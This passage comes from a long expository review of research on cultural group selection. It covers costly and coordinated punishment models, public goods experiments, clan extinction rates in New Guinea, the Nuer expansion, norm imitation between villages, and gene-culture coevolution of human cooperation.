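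The third type, cooperators who never punish, outcompetes the punishers within each group. But as punishers become rare, the cooperators lose their protection against selfish members, who shirk more and do better than they do. With 20 groups of 20 people, 12 per cent immigration per generation and only selfish people at the start, the simulation settled at roughly equal numbers of the three types.

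Bowles and Gintis stress that this result does not depend on kinship or group extinction. Groups still compete, however, because any group that falls below six members disbands and migrants from the most populous groups take over its site.

### The first punishers

A lone punisher among defectors has to punish everyone and gets very little in return. Boyd and Mathew (2007), in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, note that chance can eventually make punishers common, but that this can take so long that most of the time there is no punishment and no cooperation. They were commenting on a model by Christoph Hauert and colleagues in which people may also opt out of joint projects and live off some solitary activity. When everyone defects, those who opt out replace the defectors, and cooperators can then replace those who opt out, which results in a cycle.

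In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) proposed a more direct explanation of how costly punishment could evolve. They objected that people in earlier models and most experiments punish automatically and alone, while ethnographers describe people who gossip first and act only when enough others agree.

In their model, groups of 18 form and stay together for 25 periods on average. Punishers first send a costly signal that they are willing to punish. Each punisher acts only if at least a threshold number of others, τ, have also signalled. If too few have, punishers neither cooperate nor punish, and lose only the cost of the signal. Non-punishers cooperate once they have been punished. The total cost of punishing also falls as more punishers take part. When four act together, each bears a sixteenth of the cost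 of punishing alone, so their combined cost is a quarter of a lone punisher's.

Punishing is advantageous only in a group with exactly τ + 1 punishers, where cooperation would collapse if one dropped out. With fewer punishers, signaling achieves nothing, and with more, any one of them could leave the punishing to the others. If groups form at random, most thresholds have two stable outcomes, one with no punishers and one with a mixture of punishers and non-punishers. Punishers cannot spread when they are rare, because they seldom end up in the same group.

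Slight kinship can let punishers spread from very low numbers. Boyd and colleagues set relatedness at 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups, and considered punishers who act only if at least one, two or three others will too. These punishers can spread if the total benefit of a cooperative act is four times its cost, but not if it is only twice the cost. For unconditional help to spread in a group of 18 with the same relatedness, the benefit would have to be more than eight times the cost. If each punisher needs three others to join in, four of the 18 have to punish, and this secures about two thirds of the possible gains from cooperation.

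In this model, second-order free riders, who cooperate when they see enough signals but never punish, do not displace punishers. They do better than people who cooperate only after being punished, and so replace them. Punishers persist because the benefit of their presence outweighs the burden of punishing in groups that would otherwise have one punisher too few. The same results hold for groups of 72 if the benefit of cooperation is somewhat larger, but the model does not cover groups anywhere near as large as a village of a thousand. Because the model concerns inherited dispositions, it does not depend on culture.

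### Punishment in the laboratory

The best-known evidence that people punish at their own expense comes from an experiment that the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002. Four people each received 20 units of money and could put some of it into a common project. Every unit contributed returned 0.4 units to each of them, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group gained. According to Sigmund (2007), participants played six rounds without punishment and six with it, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups so that nobody met the same person twice. In the rounds with punishment, a player could pay 1 unit to take 3 from somebody else.

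Contributions declined from round to round without punishment and rose with it. Punishers could not expect to gain, because a free rider who started contributing would then benefit other people. Sigmund adds that punishment usually lowered average income, since both the punisher and the punished lost money. The loss should shrink once most people cooperate and the threat of punishment is enough to keep them cooperating. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested this in 2008 with games of 50 rounds, and by the end groups that could punish were earning more than groups that could not.

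People also punish at their own expense in other games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept the split or reject it, in which case both get nothing. Guala reports that people in North America and western Europe reject offers of 30 per cent or less about half the time. Bystanders will also pay to punish someone who has cheated another person, though this does not always raise cooperation.

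Researchers then ran these games in other societies. Henrich and colleagues reported in 2006 that some people in all 15 populations they studied would pay to punish unequal offers, but that this willingness varied widely, and that people gave more in populations where it was greater. Punishment by bystanders was least common in the smallest societies, which fits better with norms that developed as societies grew than with an instinct left over from life in small bands.

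In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported on students in 16 cities who had played the same kind of game. In Boston, Nottingham and Melbourne, players mostly punished those who contributed less than they did. In Athens, Muscat and several other cities, many also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, and punishment did little to raise contributions. This antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak. The finding fits Boyd and Richerson's 1992 result better than it fits a general human urge to defend cooperation, because people can also use punishment against contributors.

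Most of these experiments also prevent punished players from retaliating. Guala reports that when the rules allow retaliation, punished players avenge about a quarter of the sanctions. Cooperation then falls to roughly its level without punishment, and total earnings are among the lowest in games of this kind.

### Do people punish like this outside the laboratory?

Guala accepts that participants in these games will pay to punish, but he disputes the claim that such punishment sustains cooperation in real communities. Few if any experiments had tested that claim, and the ethnographies its supporters cite mostly describe something else.

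Guala distinguishes the absolute cost of punishing, which is what the punisher gives up, from the relative cost, which is how much worse off punishers are than second-order free riders, who leave punishment to others. If everyone shares the burden equally, there is no relative cost and there are no second-order free riders. Both costs appear to be low in foraging societies. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner recorded 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi, a !Kung people of the Kalahari, and found that 8 per cent had bad consequences for the punishers. Guala points out that these included broken friendships and the departure of a group member. Only 2 per cent of episodes came to blows, and nobody was seriously hurt. None of the cases that ended badly for the punisher involved sharing or economic free riding.

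The Hadza of Tanzania told the anthropologist Frank Marlowe that they usually deal with a lazy or stingy person by moving camp. Guala retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of Cephu, an Mbuti hunter in the Congo who secretly set up his net in front of everyone else's and speared the first animal to flee from the beaters. The others mocked him, and one of the headmen quietly suggested that he might leave. Cephu's few families could not hunt efficiently alone, so he apologised. The others emptied his huts and cooking pots of meat, but one of them later brought him some food.

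This was punishment, but a whole camp carried it out against one man, and the punishers ate what they took from him. Individuals in such societies do commit violence, mostly over adultery. Guala reports that this violence tends to start feuds and split groups, and that people often regard the killer as polluted.

Bowles, Boyd and colleagues (2012), in *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly*, replied that people's behaviour in the experiments predicts how they cooperate in daily life. They also argued that field studies of societies without courts or police show that punishment is essential and often costly. Sarah Mathew, a co-author, had been studying how Turkana herders in Kenya punish cowardice in raids. Guala answered in *Strong reciprocity is real* (2012) that strong reciprocity exists as a motive, but that nobody had shown that uncoordinated costly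 punishment sustains cooperation outside the laboratory.

The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests, since Boyd, Gintis and Bowles had described uncoordinated punishment as unrealistic in 2010. Guala's evidence most weakens the 2003 simulation, in which individuals punish on their own and punishers survive only if groups compete. It is weaker evidence against Henrich and Boyd's argument, which works better the less punishers lose by punishing. But if punishers lose as little as they did by taking Cephu's meat, self-interest may be enough to explain the sanctions, at least in a camp where everyone knows everyone.

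Guala doubts that the same methods work among strangers. He argues that communities that solve such problems on a larger scale usually have institutions that coordinate punishment and lower its cost. But he accepts that punishment can sustain very different norms, good and bad, and sees selection between groups as one possible way the more productive norms come to prevail.

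## How group competition spreads norms, 1995 to 2004

Punishment and conformity can keep the farmers of a village digging their canal, but they can also sustain a norm of not digging. Competition between groups must then determine which norm becomes common. Henrich distinguishes three ways this can happen. A group with a better norm may defeat its neighbours in war, its population may grow faster than theirs, or the neighbours may copy the norm. These processes differ greatly in speed, and war was the first whose speed anyone estimated from field data.

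### Clan extinction in New Guinea

In "Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?" (1995), Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson tested Boyd and Richerson's 1990 model, in which some groups collapse and others settle their land. They used anthropologists' reports from New Guinea, where small farming communities had fought each other until recently.

Some of the best data came from studies of the Mae Enga, who live in the central highlands of New Guinea. The anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt estimated that 35 per cent of their men died of causes related to war. According to Peter Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle*, a clan typically ended when it lost a war to a neighbour and most of its members fled to other clans where they had relatives. Soltis and his co-authors counted such a clan as extinct even though many of its members survived.

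If one of 14 equally large clans is defeated and its members scatter evenly among the others, the newcomers make up about 7 per cent of each host clan and have good reason to adopt its norms. The defeated clan's norms then disappear, though many of its genes survive. New clans usually formed when an existing clan split, so they started with their parent clan's norms, as the 1990 model requires.

To see how fast a norm could spread in this way, suppose that ten clans in a hundred have a norm that fully protects them from dying out. Suppose also that 18 per cent of the other clans die out in each generation, as among the Mae Enga, and that all surviving clans are equally likely to split and fill the gaps. After one generation, about 16 of the 90 clans without the norm have died out. Once the remaining 84 clans have filled the gaps, about 12 clans in a hundred have the norm.

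The ratio of clans with the norm to clans without it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e) in each generation. For the norm to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of clans, this ratio has to rise from 1/9 to 9, which is an 81-fold increase. The number of generations needed is

t = ln 81 / −ln(1 − e)

At the Mae Enga rate, this is 22 generations of 25 years, or about 550 years. The table applies the formula to the main cases in the 1995 paper.

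| People | Groups | Extinctions | Years covered | Extinct per 25 years | Years for a norm to rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mae Enga | 14 | 5 | 50 | 17.9% | 560 |
| Mendi | 9 | 3 | 50 | 16.7% | 600 |
| Fore and Usurufa | 8 to 24 | 1 | 10 | 10.4 to 31.3% | 290 to 1,000 |
| Tor | 26 | 4 | 40 | 9.6% | 1,090 |
| Maring | 13 | 1 | 25 | 7.7% | 1,370 |

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson concluded that a single group-beneficial norm would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread. The review *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites their extinction rate as 10 per cent every 25 years, at which a norm would take slightly more than 1,000 years to spread. These are minimum times because real norms do not protect a group completely. A norm that halved the risk of extinction would need about 1,050 years at the Mae Enga extinction rate.

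By this estimate, war between small groups spreads norms too slowly to explain changes that take a generation or two, such as Japan's turn to pacifism after 1945. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the idea that most of a society's customs exist because groups without them died out, since each custom would have needed centuries to spread. But farming began more than 10,000 years ago, which leaves time for ten or twenty such norms to spread one after another. Henrich considers this about the right pace for human history. He thinks genetic explanations predict change that is too slow, and explanations based on rational choice predict change that is too fast.

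However, the data are thin. The table contains only 14 extinctions, and two of the five rates are each based on a single extinction. According to Turchin, the paper's estimates range from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent per generation. At the lowest rate, a norm would need almost 7,000 years to spread. Turchin notes in *Counterproductive Way of War* that Meggitt began his fieldwork only in 1955. By then the colonial authorities had largely stopped the fighting, so he had to rely heavily on people's memories of earlier wars.

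### Which groups compete

Turchin's main objection is that clans are too small a unit. Among the Enga, related clans form tribes, tribes form dialect groups such as the Mae Enga, and the dialect groups share one language. Clans often die out, but larger units rarely do. New Guinea has more than a thousand languages, which could hardly have survived if language groups had regularly destroyed each other.

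War can spread a norm only if the winners' norms differ from the losers'. Clans that speak the same dialect and marry each other probably share most of their norms, so one Mae Enga clan can replace another without changing norms much. The estimate of 500 to 1,000 years therefore applies only to a norm that is already established in some clans and not in others. The extinction rates do not show how often norms come to differ between clans in this way.

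To explain where large states arose, Turchin contrasts New Guinea's mountains and forests with the Eurasian steppe, where a few peoples repeatedly spread their languages over thousands of kilometres. The contrast also suggests looking for cultural group selection where whole peoples with different institutions compete, as they did in the southern Sudan.

### The Nuer and the Dinka

The Nuer and the Dinka are neighboring cattle-herding peoples who lived in similar country and had the same technology. In the nineteenth century the Nuer took over much of the Dinka's land. Henrich dates the expansion to the eighteenth century at one point in his article, but he also gives the usual starting date of about 1820. His source is *The Nuer Conquest* (1985) by the anthropologist Raymond Kelly, who estimated that the Nuer roughly quadrupled their territory before the end of the nineteenth century.

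Henrich attributes the Nuer's success to their kinship system. A Dinka political group was no larger than its members' wet-season camp. The Nuer traced descent through the male line and organised their tribes as a hierarchy of lineages. Two lineages descended from brothers might feud but would unite against the descendants of their grandfather's brother, and all of them would unite against outsiders. If the smallest lineage could raise 50 men and each level above it joined two equal branches, the fifth level could raise 1,600 without a chief.

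The Dinka kept about nine cows for every bull and often ate beef, while the Nuer kept two cows for every bull and rarely slaughtered cows. A herd with 18 cows would thus have about two bulls among the Dinka and nine among the Nuer, so the Nuer needed pasture for 27 animals and the Dinka for about 20.

Kelly traced the expansion to bridewealth, the cattle that a groom's family gives to the bride's. Nuer families had to give more cattle than Dinka families, so they built up larger herds and needed more dry-season pasture. His explanation is compatible with Henrich's, because the herds could explain why the Nuer needed land, and the lineages could explain how they were able to take it.

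In 1961, the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins had suggested that the Nuer lineage system was partly a result of expansion. In his view, the Dinka had settled mostly empty land and never needed to unite on a large scale, while the Nuer had to push into land that others already held. The historian Douglas Johnson has stressed that floods drove the Nuer out of their homeland and that the two peoples had peaceful ties, including marriages. If floods caused much of the expansion, it is weaker evidence of the merits of Nuer institutions.

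Whatever its cause, the expansion spread Nuer norms much further than Nuer genes. The Nuer killed some Dinka and drove others away, but they also captured many and adopted them into Nuer lineages. E. E. Evans-Pritchard, an anthropologist who lived with the Nuer in the 1930s, thought that people of Dinka descent made up at least half of most Nuer tribes. With so much mixing, genetic differences between the two peoples would have shrunk quickly. Yet the adopted Dinka lived by Nuer rules, and the Nuer kept their way of life in what had been Dinka country. This is good evidence that neighbouring peoples can differ for reasons other than their environment, and that such differences can survive heavy migration.

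The Nuer conquest of the Dinka is weaker evidence about which norm won, because the two peoples differed in their lineages, herds, diet and marriage payments, and a single conquest cannot separate the effects of these differences. The conquest was also much faster than the New Guinea estimate would suggest, perhaps because an entire people was expanding at its neighbours' expense, whereas the estimate is for scattered wars among small clans.

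In *Is cultural group selection enough?*, the anthropologist Dwight Read objected to later work by Richerson and others. His objection suggests why the Dinka did not copy the Nuer system. He argues that a society's systems of ideas belong to its organisation, not to its individual members. On this view, a Dinka man who followed Nuer kinship rules on his own would have had no lineage to call on, so he could gain the benefits of those rules only by joining the Nuer.

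### Growing faster

A norm can also spread without fighting if the people who follow it raise more children and pass it on to them. Henrich calls this process demographic swamping and considers it the slowest of the three, operating over millennia. If people with the norm raise 5 per cent more children per generation than their neighbours, a slightly adapted version of the clan extinction formula gives about 90 generations, or 2,250 years, for the norm to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the population.

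His example is the spread of early farmers, who gradually confined foragers to land unfit for crops. Farming took roughly 2,500 years to get from Greece to Britain. This shows that a way of life can spread through population growth. It is weaker evidence about cooperation, because farming feeds more people per square kilometre even if each family works only for itself.

When a group grows by having more children, its genes spread along with its norms, since the children inherit both. A norm that relies only on this growth spreads no faster than its followers' genes, unless outsiders also join the group and learn its norms.

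### Copying better-off neighbours

By 2002 Boyd and Richerson thought existing models could explain why group-beneficial norms persist but not why they are so common. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, they modelled people who sometimes copy successful members of neighbouring groups.

In *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, the economist Jason Collins (2012) recounts Boyd and Richerson's example about drinking. Some people drink although it harms them in the long run, because they care mostly about the present. People with puritanical norms disapprove of drinkers, which makes drinking less attractive, so everyone is better off in a village of puritans than in a village of tolerant people. But puritans and tolerant people annoy each other, and each does better among their own kind. An isolated village therefore ends up with one norm or the other.

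A made-up example shows how the better norm can spread from one village to the next. When two puritans deal with each other, each gains 2 units. Two tolerant people gain 1 each, and a mixed pair gains nothing. If p is the share of puritans in a village, puritans earn 2p on average and tolerant people earn 1 − p, so puritans do better only if they make up more than a third of the village. A few puritans in an isolated village of otherwise tolerant people would soon give up their norm.

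The tolerant village now has a village of puritans next door. In each round, everyone compares themselves with one other person and adopts that person's norm with a probability of 50 per cent, plus 25 percentage points for every unit by which the other person is better off. A tolerant villager earns 1 and a puritan next door earns 2, so a tolerant villager who compares himself with that puritan switches with a probability of 75 per cent. He then earns almost nothing at home, and he is likely to switch back when he next compares himself with a tolerant neighbour.

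The outcome depends on how often people in the tolerant village compare themselves with people in the puritan one. If 4 per cent of their comparisons are with the puritan village, puritans never make up more than about 9 per cent of the tolerant village. When more than about 5 per cent of comparisons are with the puritan village, people convert faster than earlier converts give up, and the puritans' share eventually passes one third. From then on, puritans in the tolerant village also do better than their tolerant neighbours. If 10 per cent of comparisons are with the puritan village, half of the tolerant village has adopted the puritan norm after 10 rounds and more than 95 per cent after 14.

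The same contact has little effect on the puritan village. A puritan who meets a tolerant outsider compares a payoff of 2 with a payoff of 1 and switches with a probability of only 25 per cent. When 10 per cent of comparisons cross the boundary, tolerant people remain at about 3 per cent of the puritan village.

If people reconsider their norms once a year, the change in the tolerant village takes 14 years, whereas clan extinction takes 550 years at the Mae Enga rate. The converted village can then influence the next one. Henrich calls this process prestige-biased group selection and expects it to work within decades or centuries. It is fast because it doesn't require anyone to die, move or lose a war. People need enough contact with other groups for the better norm to start spreading among them, but not so much that their own norms break down.

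Copying also lets norms from different groups combine. Henrich imagines one group with an efficient inheritance system, another whose members cooperate to put up large buildings, and a third whose lineages can mobilise many warriors. If groups only replaced each other, the winner would wipe out the other two groups' useful norms and have to develop them again. If people copy their neighbours, all three norms can end up in the same group, which then outcompetes the rest.

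Collins doubts that this is group selection. He argues that individuals copy other individuals, and that the norm's spread within the new group seems to require that it benefits those who adopt it. In the example, he is right about the later stage, when puritans are more than a third of the village. Before that, a puritan does worse than the tolerant people around him, and the norm spreads only because a neighboring village as a whole is better off. Richerson et al. use "group selection" for selection on inherited differences at any level above the individual, and the early stage fits that definition. Collins prefers the label "cultural group dynamics".

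A more practical limit is that people can copy only what they notice. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of gangs, local groups of lobster fishers who share a territory. Neighbouring gangs can see the antennas on a gang's boats and copy its use of radios. They cannot see a good bookkeeping system, which may spread only if gangs with one grow and gangs without one fail.

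Copying successful people can also spread free riding from one village to another, just as it does within a village that tolerates it. Copying therefore spreads norms best when conformity or punishment has already made them worth following.

### Problems that groups share

Competition between groups can favour a norm only if the norm's benefits stay within the group. Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth (2026), in *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*, show this with a simulation of people who harvest a renewable resource. Each person occupies one square of a grid at a time and needs energy to survive and reproduce. Restrained harvesters never take more than the resource can replace, while unrestrained ones take as much as they physically can. People also carry a coloured marker of group membership, which they can change by imitating others.

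They follow different rules about whom to attack, whom to let harvest on their land and whether to monitor others' harvesting. These rules represent three of the principles that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom identified in communities that had long managed shared fisheries, forests or pastures successfully. Such communities know who may use the resource and where its boundaries are, and they monitor how much people take.

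In one version of the simulation, the resource grows separately on each square, and people harvest from their own square and the adjoining ones they can access. Unrestrained harvesters still do better as individuals, but groups that restrain themselves do so much better that restraint persists, and rules like Ostrom's become dominant. In the other version, everyone draws on a single global stock. Restraint then helps every group equally, so it gives restrained groups no advantage, and both the resource and the population always collapse.

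The canal is a problem of the first kind, because its water reaches only the village that digs it. A river that several villages fish is closer to the second kind. A village that limits its catch leaves more fish for its rivals, so neither war, population growth nor imitation would favour its norm.

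## Genes that adapt to norms, 1998 to 2026

In a village that fines people for missing work, someone who often misses it pays more fines than his neighbours. If this leaves him with fewer children, any genes that make him unreliable become rarer. Richerson and Boyd (1997), in *The Evolution of Human Ultra-sociality*, a chapter published in 1998, proposed that much of human social psychology evolved through this kind of selection, once cultural group selection had made cooperative norms common.

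The model case of genes adapting to culture was adult milk digestion. Adults in most human populations once digested milk sugar poorly. Where people began to keep dairy animals, a gene that lets adults digest milk sugar spread within a few thousand years. People who could digest milk did better than neighbours who could not, so the gene spread without competition between groups.

### A gene for fewer lapses

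At the end of their 2001 paper on conformity and punishment, Henrich and Boyd worked out what happens to genes once cooperation and punishment are common. They assumed that customs change much faster than genes, so that the norm is already in place. People who mean to do their duty sometimes fail to, and a rare mutation lowers the probability of such a lapse by a small amount, ε. Each avoided lapse costs the carrier a day's work, C, but saves him the fines. If N people each take ρ from an offender, and k duties carry such fines, the mutation changes its carrier's payoff by about

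ε(kNρ − C)

In the earlier group of 20, work costs 10 units, each of the other 19 members fines an idler 1 unit, and people fail to work 1 per cent of the time. Suppose a mutation halves that rate, and that we count only the fines for not working.

| Group | Effect of each avoided lapse | Average effect per round |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody works or fines idlers | No lapses to avoid | 0 |
| Everyone means to work, but nobody fines idlers | −10 | −0.05 |
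| Everyone means to work and fines idlers | 19 − 10 = +9 | +0.045 |

If members earn 10 units per round on average and have children in proportion to their earnings, carriers in the last group have 0.45 per cent more children than the others. The gene then takes about 1,000 generations, or 25,000 years, to rise from 1 to 50 per cent of the population.

The gene spreads because its carriers do better than other members of their own group. The within-group part of the Price equation, which works against altruists, favours this gene. It can therefore spread without genetic differences between groups, and migration does little to slow it. A carrier who marries into another village with fines has the same advantage there, and in a village where nobody works the gene makes no difference. Competition between groups matters only at the earlier stage, when it makes norms enforced by fines common.

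Under such norms, people benefit from working, so working is not altruism. But someone who works without calculating the risk of a fine may also work when nobody is watching. This could explain why people in anonymous laboratory games give up money they could safely keep.

Henrich and Boyd found that the mutation never spreads if conformity alone sustains cooperation, as in the middle row of the table. Genes for more lapses can spread if fines are low and conformity keeps people working anyway. With one order of punishment, this happens when fines are less than half the cost of working and conformity has a weight of more than a third. Competition between groups would favour such groups because they cooperate while spending little on punishment, but the spread of unreliable people might eventually ruin them. Henrich and Boyd thought that the weight of conformity was probably much less than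 a third.

Their other reservation is harder to dismiss. Some peoples cooperate in fishing and house-building but not in war, while others cooperate in war but not in house-building. A person with an inborn urge to cooperate in everything would be at a disadvantage wherever the neighbours do not cooperate. Selection should therefore favour people who quickly learn the local rules.

### Tribal social instincts

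Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, proposed that people evolved "tribal social instincts" as their genes adapted to norms. By a tribe they mean any set of families with institutions, however simple, for cooperating with one another. In their account, early norms made groups only slightly more cooperative than those of other primates. People who learned the norms easily and avoided punishment were more likely to survive, which spread genes for emotions such as shame. These emotions let people sustain more demanding norms in larger groups, and those norms strengthened selection for the emotions.

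Such selection could happen without a system of fines, because small societies exile or execute people who cannot control their aggression, and people whose behaviour embarrasses their families have trouble finding a spouse.

Richerson and colleagues compare these instincts to Noam Chomsky's view of language, in which children are born with general principles and learn the settings of their own language. People are similarly born ready to belong to a tribe, but must learn who belongs to it, what help members owe each other and how to treat outsiders. This answers Henrich and Boyd's concern about fishing and war, since the inherited part does not specify what people should cooperate on.

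Older instincts that favour relatives and friends remained and often conflict with the newer tribal ones. Richerson and Boyd point out that robbers usually work in pairs or small gangs. Criminal organisations that grow much larger, such as the Mafia, recruit within an ethnic group and put new members through rituals. Richerson and colleagues think the 10,000 years since farming began were too short for significant genetic change in the social instincts. Large societies therefore had to develop institutions that work around a psychology suited to tribes.

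Richerson and Boyd cite two sets of experiments in support. In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues asked people whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. They then split the participants into two groups, supposedly by taste but in fact at random. When participants divided money among the others, they favoured their own group, although its members had nothing else in common.

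The psychologist Daniel Batson had participants watch "Elaine", who pretended to receive ten electric shocks, and offered them the chance to take her place. Among those told to watch objectively, about 20 per cent volunteered if they could leave after watching two shocks, and about 60 per cent if they had to watch all ten. Most of the extra volunteers apparently wanted to avoid watching. Among those asked to imagine how Elaine felt, 80 to 90 per cent volunteered in either case.

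Richerson and Boyd accept that such helping could also be a way of advertising one's value to relatives and partners. The participants were adults who had been learning norms of loyalty and kindness since childhood, so these results cannot show whether their helping was instinctive or learned.

The account also requires that people lived in tribes long before farming. Critics point to foragers such as the Shoshone of the American Great Basin, who spent most of the year in single families and gathered in winter camps of 20 or 30 families. Richerson and colleagues reply that the Shoshone kept peace among themselves over a vast area and could raise war parties of hundreds to fight the Blackfeet for bison. They add that some settlements in Ice Age France and Spain housed several hundred people, but accept that archaeology supports only weak conclusions about how these people organised themselves.

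### Norm psychology

In *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality* (2011), Chudek and Henrich described in more detail what selection had produced. They call it norm psychology, a set of mental adaptations for recognising, remembering, obeying and enforcing a community's norms.

In this account, part of the human tendency to follow norms evolved before anyone punished rule-breakers. As people came to depend on shared gestures, home bases and a division of labour between hunters and gatherers, those who followed the common practice avoided harmful misunderstandings. Punishment and reputation later made it useful to feel shame or guilt after breaking a norm and pride in living up to one. Obeying without calculation also keeps people from breaking a norm because they wrongly think they can get away with it.

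Sanctions can sustain norms that help nobody. Chudek and Henrich give the example of eating dead relatives, a custom that can spread disease. They conclude that selection mainly favoured paying attention to norms, whatever their content. A bias towards helpful behaviour could evolve once competition between groups had made most norms cooperative.

Children provide the best evidence. In experiments where they copy an adult using an object, they also copy steps that serve no purpose, even though they can leave them out. Chimpanzees in the same experiments skip those steps. Children also infer a rule after seeing an action once and object when somebody else does it differently. In a 2008 experiment by Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, an adult showed young children how to play a made-up game. When a puppet then played it another way, the three-year-olds protested.

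Chudek and Henrich report that children learn rules about sharing by watching others, impose them on other children without being asked, and still follow them weeks or months later. Children prefer to learn norms from older people and those who have proved reliable.

These findings show that children readily treat arbitrary behaviour as a rule, and the comparison with chimpanzees suggests that this readiness is partly unique to humans. The findings do not show why it evolved. Faithful copying is also the safest way to learn to make a complicated tool, so selection could have favoured it even if nobody punished people who broke rules. Learning clearly contributes a lot too, since people's generosity in economic games keeps developing until their mid-twenties.

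### Selection against aggressive men

The anthropologist Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, started from anatomy instead of norms. Domesticated mammals tend to share features that their wild relatives lack, such as shorter faces and smaller teeth. In one experiment, breeders selected silver foxes only for tameness, and other features of domestic animals appeared as well. Human skulls changed in a similar direction. The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old and already have shorter faces and smaller teeth than earlier humans. Fights within groups are also 100 to 1,000 times rarer among humans than among wild chimpanzees and bonobos.

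Wrangham concludes that humans domesticated themselves. In most primates that live in groups with several adult males, the best fighter dominates the others and has more offspring. Once language allowed weaker men to plan together, they could kill a dominant man by surprise at little risk. Among mobile hunter-gatherers, coalitions of men still control would-be despots and execute them when milder measures fail. Over many generations, such killings would have removed genes for a hot temper but left the capacity for planned violence, which the executioners needed.

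This explanation does not require competition between groups. Wrangham doubts that such competition would favour gentler men, because societies that fight more wars also tend to have more violence between individuals. Chimpanzee communities also have both violent alpha males and deadly attacks on their neighbours.

The two accounts have much in common, since Richerson and colleagues also mention exile and execution. A group that kills a bully is carrying out coordinated punishment, much as in the model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles. The accounts differ over why such punishment became common. Men who get rid of a tyrant gain food and mates, so cultural group selection is less needed to explain these killings than to explain canal building. But removing violent men makes a group more peaceful without making its members dig canals, and Wrangham allows that cultural group selection may have speeded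 up the process.

Wrangham's proposal is also hard to test. Nobody knows when language became good enough to plan a killing, and executions leave few traces. One feature of domestication, a smaller brain, appeared in humans only towards the end of the Ice Age, and researchers disagree about what it means.

### When norms began to select genes

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1975 that social evolution had made life in cities and states possible. He thought it had to counter selfish tendencies that competition between individuals kept favouring, and that moral traditions restrained human nature without changing it. If cultural group selection became important only with the first states, it had little time to change genes. The table shows the example of the gene for fewer lapses with four possible starting dates.

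| Enforced norms common since | Generations | Share of people with the gene, if it started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years ago (early states) | 200 | 2.4% |
| 10,000 years ago (farming) | 400 | 6% |
| 50,000 years ago (Upper Palaeolithic) | 2,000 | 99% |
| 250,000 years ago (Richerson and colleagues' estimate) | 10,000 | Nearly 100% |

Stronger selection would shorten these times. To reach 50 per cent in 5,000 years, the gene would have to give its carriers about 2.3 per cent more children. Chudek and Henrich think such recent change is possible, because some geneticists have found that human genetic evolution sped up in recent millennia.

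Michael Tomasello and colleagues proposed an intermediate position in 2012. In their account, early humans came to depend on partners to find food, so people who cooperated well had more partners. Group-wide norms came later, when modern humans faced competition from other groups. Cultural group selection would then have extended a cooperative psychology that already existed. Wrangham objects that choosing good partners does not explain what stopped a violent man from taking what the partners had produced.

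He also doubts that cultural group selection is old enough to explain the skulls from Jebel Irhoud. By about 300,000 years ago people were using ochre, making stone tools by a more elaborate method and carrying stone farther. No one knows whether they also had norms that differed between groups. Chudek and Henrich consider it an open question when humans came to depend on accumulated culture, but note that newer finds have pushed the date back, perhaps by hundreds of thousands of years.

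If the early date is right, cooperation in large societies rests partly on genes that older norms favored. The late date would mean that it rests on instincts that evolved through partnership or fear of coalitions. Cultural group selection could explain the spread of the institutions in either case, so the dispute is mostly about how that process affected human nature.

### The missing genes

Wrangham knew of no documented case in which cultural group selection had led to genetic change. In *Not by selection alone*, Kasser, Lala and colleagues write that researchers often think the evidence for any kind of gene-culture coevolution is limited to a few examples, such as milk digestion. They attribute this partly to confusion about which interactions between genes and culture should count as coevolution.

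Genetic adaptation is also harder to demonstrate for social traits than for milk digestion. Geneticists could compare peoples who had kept dairy animals with peoples who had not, and they knew which gene to look for. Every known society has norms, so no such comparison is possible, and a tendency to feel shame probably depends on many genes with small effects. A convincing case would have to identify gene variants that affect how people learn norms or control their temper, and show that they spread at a time when there is independent evidence of enforced norms. For now, the support comes from children, other apes and fossil skulls, so the hypothesis should be regarded as plausible but unproven.

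### Is culture replacing genes?

The economist Timothy Waring and the ecologist Zachary Wood suggest in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (2021) that culture is gradually taking over from genes as the main human inheritance system.

Waring and Wood start from the major transitions in evolution, in which cells combined into bodies and insects into colonies. Some biologists thought humans had begun a similar transition from individuals to groups but had stalled because migration keeps human groups genetically alike. Waring and Wood reply that genetic differences are the wrong evidence to look for, because groups can compete as units even when their genes mix completely if they adapt mainly through culture.

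Waring and Wood's main mechanism is cultural pre-emption, in which a cultural solution removes the pressure for a genetic one. Difficult births once killed many mothers and babies, but Caesarean sections now save them, so genes that make birth difficult disappear more slowly. Fines have the opposite effect, because they create selection on genes. In 1981 Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson argued that natural selection keeps culture "on a leash". Waring and Wood accept that this was once true, since stone tools barely changed for nearly two million years, but they see little sign of such limits today.

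Waring and Wood set out the argument more fully in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, a preprint whose published version appeared in 2025. It describes three stages, in which genes first make culture possible, then genes and culture evolve together, and finally culture solves problems before genes can respond. They think humans have recently entered the last stage but are far from completing it, and they accept that genes still play an overwhelmingly large role in shaping human traits.

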